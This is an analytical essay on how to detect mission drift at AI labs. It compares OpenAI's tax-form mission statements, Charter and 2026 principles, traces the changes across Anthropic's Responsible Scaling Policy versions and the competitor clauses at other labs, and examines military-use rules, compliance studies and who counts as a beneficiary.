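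Suppose three workshops earn points for social and economic results, and the points are weighted so that no workshop scores above 1. The first has 80 social points and 20 economic, the second has 20 and 80, and the third has 40 of each. The first workshop scores 1 if only social results count, and the second scores 1 if only economic results count. The third does best when every point is worth 0.01, which gives it 0.8 and the other two 1. No other weights would raise its score, so the choice of weights doesn't explain why it falls short of 1.

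The method can miss drift. If the first workshop changed over the years until it had 20 social points and 80 economic ones, it would score 1 both before and after. Detecting the change requires tracking the social and economic results separately. Researchers who applied the method to several years of data on Flemish sheltered workshops, which employ people with disabilities, also examined the balance between the two kinds of goal. They found signs of different types of mission drift. The best workshops did better than the rest both socially and economically, but they also leaned more toward economic goals, so a workshop can lean toward business without doing less for the people it serves.

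### What studies of AI labs lack

D'Espallier and colleagues could separate the effect of conversion from industry trends because their 66 lenders converted in different years. Among the labs, only OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later had a business partly owned by outside investors. A researcher could compare its conduct before and after its reorganizations in 2019 and October 2025. But its models, sales and competition were also changing, and with only one case the researcher couldn't tell whether the reorganizations or these other changes made the difference. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, have been for-profit companies from the start, so they have no conversion to study.

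Joynt and colleagues compared hospitals that converted with 631 that did not. The obvious comparison group for OpenAI is only two labs, which compete with it directly and differ from it in legal form and ownership. If OpenAI cut back its safety testing after a reorganization and Anthropic then did the same to keep up, comparing the two would show no effect from the reorganization.

The labs also have no common unit. Average loan balance is a crude measure, but researchers can compute it the same way for every microlender, whether in Bolivia or Bangladesh. Chatbot users, research grants and safety papers can't be added together, and a mission to benefit humanity doesn't specify who the beneficiaries are. Data envelopment analysis can combine results in different units, but it gives a score of 1 to any organization that leads its peers on even one measure. With three labs and half a dozen measures,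 all three could easily score 1.

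## Changes in mission statements and charters

Outsiders can compare two versions of a mission statement directly, even though they can't add together indicators as different as chatbot users and safety papers. All three labs publish statements of purpose, and OpenAI's tax filings provide an unusually regular series of them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a US charity, so every year it has to describe its mission in a public tax return called Form 990. The tax authority, the IRS, can use the description to judge whether a charity has kept to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

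### OpenAI's tax forms, 2016 to 2024

Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the mission text from nine years of forms.

| Form for | Mission text |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build "safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely and evenly, and "openly share our plans and capabilities". |
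| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the line about sharing its plans, along with the aim of building AI "as part of a larger community". |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" after "humanity". |
| 2021 | It now aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, instead of helping the world to build it. |
| 2022 and 2023 | It adds "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity". |
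| 2024 | One sentence replaces all of this: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." |

In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who co-wrote the 2014 paper on hybrids, pointed out that OpenAI's last change had deleted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. He concluded that OpenAI was giving profit a higher priority than safety, but acknowledged that it still mentions safety when it discusses its mission elsewhere.

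Some press coverage made claims that the forms don't support. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" was in every previous filing, but it was only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. The eight earlier forms all included the phrase "safe AI technology", so OpenAI had always mentioned safety in its mission text until it stopped. The headline is also wrong, since the mission statement had six versions and therefore changed five times.

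In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the mission box has the new sentence, which omits "safely", but the description of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Somebody probably carried the phrase over from an earlier year. A researcher who searched the whole document for "safely" would miss the change.

### An old sentence in a new place

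The sentence in the 2024 form was at least seven years old when OpenAI filed it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow, contains the same sentence, except for a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the middle. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave its goal in nearly the same words when testifying to Congress that April. The sentence was also in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation before the October 2025 restructuring, as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring.

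For several years, OpenAI described its mission one way in the Charter and another way to the IRS. Its tax form for 2024 ended the discrepancy. Altman signed the form on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the conditions for that deal, required the nonprofit and the new company to have identical missions, as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI may have copied the certificate's sentence onto the tax form just to make the documents consistent. Anyone plotting the change by tax year would place it in 2024, before the restructuring, but OpenAI filed the new text afterwards.

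OpenAI, as quoted by Gioino, says it "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. It maintains that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". That fits the history of the sentence, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left safety out of the tax form, where there was room for it and where it had always been. In the Charter, the mission sentence comes with a pledge to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and a section on long-term safety, but OpenAI brought back the sentence without either.

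The evidence that OpenAI demoted safety is therefore weak. Ebrahim makes a better argument, that it will be hard to hold boards to a goal their mission doesn't mention. But the Delaware Attorney General (2025), who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, read the mission as including safety, describing it as benefiting humanity "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". A court or a later attorney general might not read it that way.

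The clause about financial return is harder to explain away. It was in all eight earlier forms, and the Charter has no equivalent, only a pledge to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. But OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019 and promised Microsoft a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment. It kept the clause in five more forms, through the one for 2023, while taking billions from an investor that expected a return. OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit was still in control and that the cap limited what investors could demand.

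Here, conduct changed before the wording did. By the check described earlier for revised mission statements, that makes the new text look more like an excuse than a decision. Deleting a claim that no longer fit made the form more accurate and narrowed the gap between words and conduct, but it also confirmed that the conduct had changed. Anyone who watched only the mission text would have noticed the turn toward investors about six years late.

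### The Charter and the 2026 principles

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Its stated reason was that a late-stage race might leave no time for safety precautions.

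Sam Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence is the same as in the Charter, but much of the rest is different.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it | No such promise |
| Working with others on safety | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
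| Whom OpenAI owes a duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No fiduciary duty mentioned |
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist power gathering "in the hands of the few" |
| Publishing research | Publishes most of it, expects to publish less later | No commitment |
| Users | Not discussed | "Very broad latitude", with a responsibility to minimize harm |

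The 2026 line on collaboration is broader than the Charter's promise in one way, because it applies whether or not a rival is ahead. OpenAI expects that it might need to work with others until they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But this is an expectation with no specified trigger, and it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. It is a much weaker assurance for a reader who relied on the Charter.

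Altman also pledged that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". In the same text, he doesn't mention the Charter or explain why he left out the promise to assist a rival.

OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026, so it is less clear than the comparison suggests that the company has dropped the promise. Its memorandum with California requires it to publish the Charter, and describes the Charter as containing the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026) treats the promise to assist a rival as part of those principles, and asks OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remains committed to the promise. But in a policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

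The Charter is unchanged, but OpenAI's newest statement omits one of its central promises, so whether a reader finds drift depends on which document they check. The promise would be hard to enforce anyway, because the Charter names nobody to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to AGI. OpenAI could therefore keep the text indefinitely without agreeing that the condition had been met.

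### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is not a charity, and its nearest equivalent to the mission statement on a charity's annual tax form is the public benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company. Willison (2026) compared copies of the certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The wording was revised in later certificates, and by the time of its 2026 prospectus Anthropic had replaced that goal with "the long-term benefit of humanity".

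The revision changed the goal but not the activity. "Cultural, social and technological improvement" is vague, but it names three areas in which one could look for results. "Long-term benefit" doesn't specify any, and a company can defend almost any bad year as an investment in the long term. But the new wording also gives directors a firmer basis for refusing a profitable product whose risks would only appear later. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explaining that the purpose lets its board weigh the long-term effects of deploying a system alongside stockholders' interests. The change is weak evidence of drift in either direction.

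Neither version of the clause contains the word "safe". If leaving that word out of a mission statement showed that a lab put profit first, Anthropic would have put profit first from its first day. Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that Ebrahim's inference needs more support than the missing word.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that, according to experts, Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. She notes that Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its own 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused Google of leaving it behind.

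Google DeepMind's line about building AI responsibly to benefit humanity is closer to that motto than to Anthropic's clause. It appears on a website, where Google can reword it without telling anyone, and Alphabet has no public benefit purpose to back it up. A researcher would have to assemble a dated history of the line from archived copies, which record the wording only on the days when somebody saved the page.

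### Counting words across a decade

Mission statements are a tiny part of what a lab publishes. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined a much larger body of text: 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 publications it wrote or co-wrote, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and counted how often each concept appeared per year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the documents that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

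OpenAI rarely mentioned ethics on its website. Some form of the word appears in 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 percent, and 11 of those use it only once. It was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers reviewed, or 17 percent. The website article that used the word most was about a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his previous job title at Uber.

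| Mentions in website articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Benefiting humanity | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and compliance, diverging from its initial mission, and that this amounts to ethics-washing, or using ethical language for the sake of reputation. Their counts only partly support the first conclusion. Safety does dominate, but "ethics" doesn't appear at all from 2015 to 2018, and its low peak came in 2024, so OpenAI did not start with a vocabulary of ethics and gradually abandon it.

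The counts are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. Mentions of the study's nine main concepts rose about sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that much of the increase came from OpenAI writing more. As a share of those mentions, "safe" fell from 63 percent in 2019 to 33 percent in 2022, then rose to 51 percent in 2024.

Even the shares can mislead, because words change meaning. "Policy" peaked in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its actions, but by 2023 it more often meant rules for people. Some mentions of "safety" in 2019 refer to Safety Gym, a piece of software. Reading a sample of the passages catches such problems, as it did when the researchers checked "ethics", but it can't account for articles that OpenAI removed before they collected the rest. Because the study covers only one company, it also can't show whether OpenAI's language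 changed more than its rivals' did.

OpenAI used the word "safety" most in 2024, but dropped it from the mission statement in its tax form for that year. These two measures of its language conflict, and neither measures how safely the lab behaved. Researchers would have to compare the language with the lab's conduct before calling it ethics-washing, and Wilfley and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

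### What it costs to change the words

An edit is better evidence of a decision when it is difficult to make. Before OpenAI's company can change the mission in its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice and then approve the change in writing. The memorandum has no such procedure for revising the Charter, a tax form or a statement of principles on the website. A change to the certificate would therefore be much stronger evidence of the lab's intentions than any wording change OpenAI has made so far.

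*Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's statement on its restructuring, describes the organization as a nonprofit founded in 2015 and still dedicated to the same mission. That fairly describes the general aim, but the 2016 tax form worded the mission differently and included a commitment to openness that the current version lacks. The current wording is easy to keep because it is so broad that hardly any business decision would plainly contradict it.

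The line about openly sharing "plans and capabilities" was easier to contradict, and it appeared on two forms before OpenAI dropped it. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, so dropping the line could have been a sensible adaptation. Because the line was specific, outsiders could see what had been removed and check whether OpenAI was publishing less and whether safety explained it.

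## Changes in safety and usage commitments

A lab's safety promises are usually specific enough to check, as OpenAI's old line about sharing its plans was. Most are in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Usage rules, which define what customers may do with a model, are similarly specific. Both change often, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023, so researchers need a consistent way to tell whether a revision weakened a promise.

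### How to code a commitment

Coding a commitment means splitting it into parts and recording each one:

- **Trigger:** the event that brings the promise into force, such as a model passing a test for dangerous knowledge.
- **Action:** what the lab will then do.
- **Decider:** who judges whether the trigger has occurred, and who can rewrite the rule.
- **Escape clause:** the circumstances that release the lab from the promise.

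To compare two versions of a commitment, the researcher looks for situations in which they require different things. The new version is weaker in situations where only the old one required a pause, and stronger where only the new one does. If both require the same conduct in every situation, the revision only clarifies the wording.

One revision can weaken some promises and strengthen others, so it is better to code each clause than to rate the whole document. Simply counting the weakened and strengthened clauses would be misleading, though, because halting training is a far greater burden on a lab than publishing a report.

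### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) matched sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to increasingly dangerous capabilities. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not comply with the safeguards for that model's level. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

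The escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A footnote added that dangers in other companies' models would not make the same dangers acceptable in Anthropic's own. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

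Anthropic first weakened the promise in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, points to a footnote that widened the escape clause. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did this, it would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic's summary of that version's notable changes doesn't mention the footnote, so a researcher who relied on the summary would miss it.

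Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, went much further. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes most delays depend on the competition.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic can't meet the safeguards that a model's capabilities call for | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model without adequate safeguards, and either it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
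| Action | Pause training or delay release | Delay development and release as needed |
| Decider | The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and the trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose |
| Escape clause | Extreme emergency | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

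Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies differ most when its own safeguards aren't ready and it is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor. The 2026 policy drops the 2023 requirement to pause in that situation. This seriously weakens the commitment, because a lab is most tempted to skip a pause when it is in a close race with a careless rival.

Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that Anthropic was approaching and kept only a much higher one. Under the previous policy, a model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6,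 as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into force, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

Some later changes made the policy stronger. Version 3.0 requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a report. But it also lets Anthropic show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

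Another addition, made in April, states that Anthropic may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. By July, the wording was that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". The addition makes the policy clearer but doesn't require anything new, because Anthropic was always free to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, but passing them doesn't prove that the danger is high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a study by the research organization RAND that found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not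 possible".

The policy itself also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The footnote in its 2023 policy had rejected a closely related argument, that danger from rivals' models could excuse danger from Anthropic's own.

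Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning. They point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company won't follow. They would have liked more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals.

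Their point about honesty leaves open whether people had good reason to rely on the promise. Williams and Freund think that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Grimes and colleagues' definition of drift depends on what audiences perceive, so by that definition the rewrite is drift even if the 2024 footnote had already made the promise conditional.

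### The same clause at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model still rated "high" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated "critical". Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was looser. If a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the lab would pause development or release, or take other measures such as more precise tests.

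Both labs added conditions about competitors in 2025, a few months after Anthropic had widened its own escape clause.

| Lab and date | What rivals would have to do | What the lab could then do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Make the case for regulation to the US government |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt some of its own | None specified |
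| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements | Admit it publicly, not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

OpenAI's condition is the narrowest, because it applies only after a rival has released something, which outsiders can usually see. Anthropic's could apply when a rival was merely close to a threshold, which is hard for anyone outside that company to verify. Google DeepMind's is the hardest to check, because it doesn't specify how many companies must fall short or by how much.

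In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the index, in which seven experts assess AI companies. The index also noted with concern that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and that it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

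Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several panel members have serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns matter more for judging whether the promises are adequate than for determining whether the clauses changed, which anyone can check in the documents.

### Military use

Usage rules are easier to code than safety frameworks because each rule applies to a type of customer or use. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its usage policy's ban on "military and warfare" applications but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and dropped both promises in February 2025. By that summer, the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

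OpenAI and Google have clearly weakened their rules, since each now allows work it used to forbid. It is less clear that they have departed from their missions. A blanket military ban also rules out defending hospitals from hackers, and a lab could argue that helping democracies defend themselves benefits humanity. But the labs could have made the same argument when they wrote the bans, so they would need to explain what they have learned about safety since then. Gaining a large new customer would not be a sufficient explanation.

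Anthropic's record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that once banned military applications and later sought defense work. But in early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is better evidence of commitment than a written policy, because Anthropic gave up revenue and angered a powerful customer to keep the restriction.

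A later episode shows how little the restriction covers. According to the Institute, journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses its model, it will struggle to enforce its restrictions, and outsiders can't check whether the military observes them.

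The restrictions also leave room for other offensive work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations.

### Studies of kept and broken promises

Researchers can also check whether labs kept a fixed set of promises. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50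 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would still score zero if it kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. The ranking may also favor companies that publish a lot. A low score therefore means only that the public can't confirm whether the company kept a promise.

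At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including all three labs promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set, and made no exception for what competitors do. The labs later adopted conditions that do depend on competitors, which are hard to reconcile with this promise. A lab could still technically comply, because it chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

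*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the frameworks, so a lab could score badly and still keep every commitment it made.

In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, had left some standard techniques out of its tests, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin its policy described. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. The lapses are small, but Anthropic responded to two of them by relaxing the rule it had failed to follow. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. It explained, plausibly,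 that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate the margin reliably.

Anthropic has also kept some of its newer promises. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August followed the first one in February. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic set that goal itself and made its own judgment that it had met it.

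### Moving goalposts or better judgment

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers call the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any lab's safety commitments as worthless.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had held a different view of future changes. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is reasonable for technical details like testing intervals but less convincing for the promise to pause, because such a promise is meant to bind the company when pausing becomes inconvenient.

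In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can reduce risk across the industry by setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. This has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and 11 other companies now have them. But companies that copy Anthropic's stricter rules may also copy its looser ones. The order in which the competitor clauses appeared is consistent with that, though the other labs could easily have had the idea independently.

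Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- **Timing.** If labs relax rules mainly when a model is about to trigger them, that suggests convenience. Anthropic's changes in May 2025 and February 2026 fit this pattern. It is not conclusive, since a lab also learns most about a threshold as it approaches it.
- **Direction.** Honest learning should sometimes show that a costly promise was too weak. Anthropic has mostly strengthened its promises about reporting and review, and weakened those that could stop a model.
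- **Lobbying.** A lab that can't pause alone because of its rivals should want laws that bind all of them. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic's efforts lagged behind its own logic. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits on using AI to build better AI.
- **Conduct when the excuse disappears.** If rivals adopt strong safeguards, or a law requires them, a lab that blamed competition should restore its promise.

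Calls for a joint pause are weaker evidence. In June, Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have also expressed conditional support. None of them has to act until the others agree, so a lab could make the same statement whether or not it wanted to pause.

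On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had held back new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, while Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If Anthropic was neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals, its weakened policy didn't require a delay, and the company was more cautious than it had promised to be.

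The six-week delay counts against the view that Anthropic dropped the promise because it never intended to pause. But it is a fairly mild test, because the delay is short and the company's shares rose about 7 percent on the news. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a rival released a stronger model would be much more persuasive.

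## Who counts as a beneficiary when the mission is to benefit humanity

Anthropic's customers had to wait about six weeks longer for its next model. The people most likely to benefit were those whom misuse might have harmed, many of whom have never used Claude. Whether the delay served a mission to benefit humanity depends on how much each group counts.

Because "all of humanity" includes everyone, a lab can completely change its *beneficiary mix* (the share of each group among the people it serves) and still be serving part of humanity. Outsiders have to interpret the phrase more narrowly before they can measure drift.

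### Five readings of "humanity"

A lab that cuts its testing short and releases a strong new model three months early can appear to be serving its mission or drifting from it, depending on who counts as a beneficiary.

| Who counts | How the early release could serve them | How it could fail them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They get a better tool sooner | More faults reach them |
| People without access | Others use the model to develop medicines they need | They fall further behind those who have it |
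| Workers whose jobs change | They get more done and may earn more | Employers cut jobs before workers can prepare |
| Future generations | Scientific progress starts earlier | They inherit any permanent damage |
| Everyone exposed to catastrophic risk | Society finds weaknesses while models are less powerful | The model helps someone do great harm, or rivals rush to catch up |

Some people who use AI are also harmed by it. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries. One American said Claude had helped them get a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. Another said their employer had laid them off to replace them with an AI system. A measure based on the number of users would count both as beneficiaries.

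The groups' interests can also conflict on a large scale. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In the scenarios with the fastest growth, society becomes far wealthier, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. A lab that helped bring this about would benefit people on average but harm many of those workers unless the gains were shared.

The labs' documents help a little with choosing a reading. OpenAI promised in its early tax forms to spread the benefits widely and evenly, which makes people without access important. Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity's "long-term benefit", which gives future generations a strong claim. Neither document explains how to trade off one group's interests against another's.

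### What the law adds

Charity law normally requires an indefinite class of beneficiaries, meaning that nobody can list them all in advance. A fund for poor children in a city can qualify, but a fund for three named children does not. "All of humanity" easily meets this requirement.

However, belonging to such a class doesn't give a person a right to a particular share. A charity's board can generally choose whom to help as long as it serves the charity's purpose, which the state attorney general usually enforces. If the OpenAI Foundation spent most of its money on one disease or in one country, leaving other people out probably wouldn't by itself break the law.

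Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. These plausibly include workers who lose their jobs to its products, even if they never use them. But directors only have to balance these interests, and the law doesn't specify how much weight each one gets. It therefore doesn't settle which reading of "beneficiary" an outsider should use to measure drift.

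### Users by country and income

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, which is about one person in eight. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025.

By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compares countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. It shows that since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in relative terms in countries with lower scores.

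OpenAI's user base has grown faster in poorer countries than elsewhere, so those countries make up a larger share of its users than before. By the usual measure of beneficiary mix, this is the opposite of drift. But OpenAI's charts show growth relative to a starting level without giving that level, and a group that grows quickly from a low level can still fall further behind in absolute terms.

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 uses ChatGPT in a poor country, and 100 in 1,000 use it in a rich country of the same size. Use then grows fivefold in the poor country and doubles in the rich one. The poor country's share of their combined users rises from 1 percent to 2.4 percent, but the gap between them widens from 99 users per 1,000 people to 195.

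OpenAI also says the adoption gap is closing, citing countries that have climbed its ranking of messages sent per person. The biggest climbers in the second quarter of 2026 included Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, none of which is a low-income country. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart countries are. The growth charts leave out countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, so they omit some of the people with the least access.

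Claude use is very uneven across countries. Anthropic (2026) calculates a usage index by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the country uses Claude as much as expected for its working-age population. In the figures Anthropic published in September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria.

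Much of this gap reflects income. Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher income per person had, on average, a 0.7 percent higher usage index. At that rate, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person.

Poorer countries have not been catching up. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 percent. Low-adoption countries fell slightly further behind, although use became more even across US states.

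This is weak evidence of drift because the change is small and the latest sample covers only about a week. Claude was also already mainly a rich-country product when Anthropic first measured its use this way, so the figures can't show a departure from a time when it served poorer countries better.

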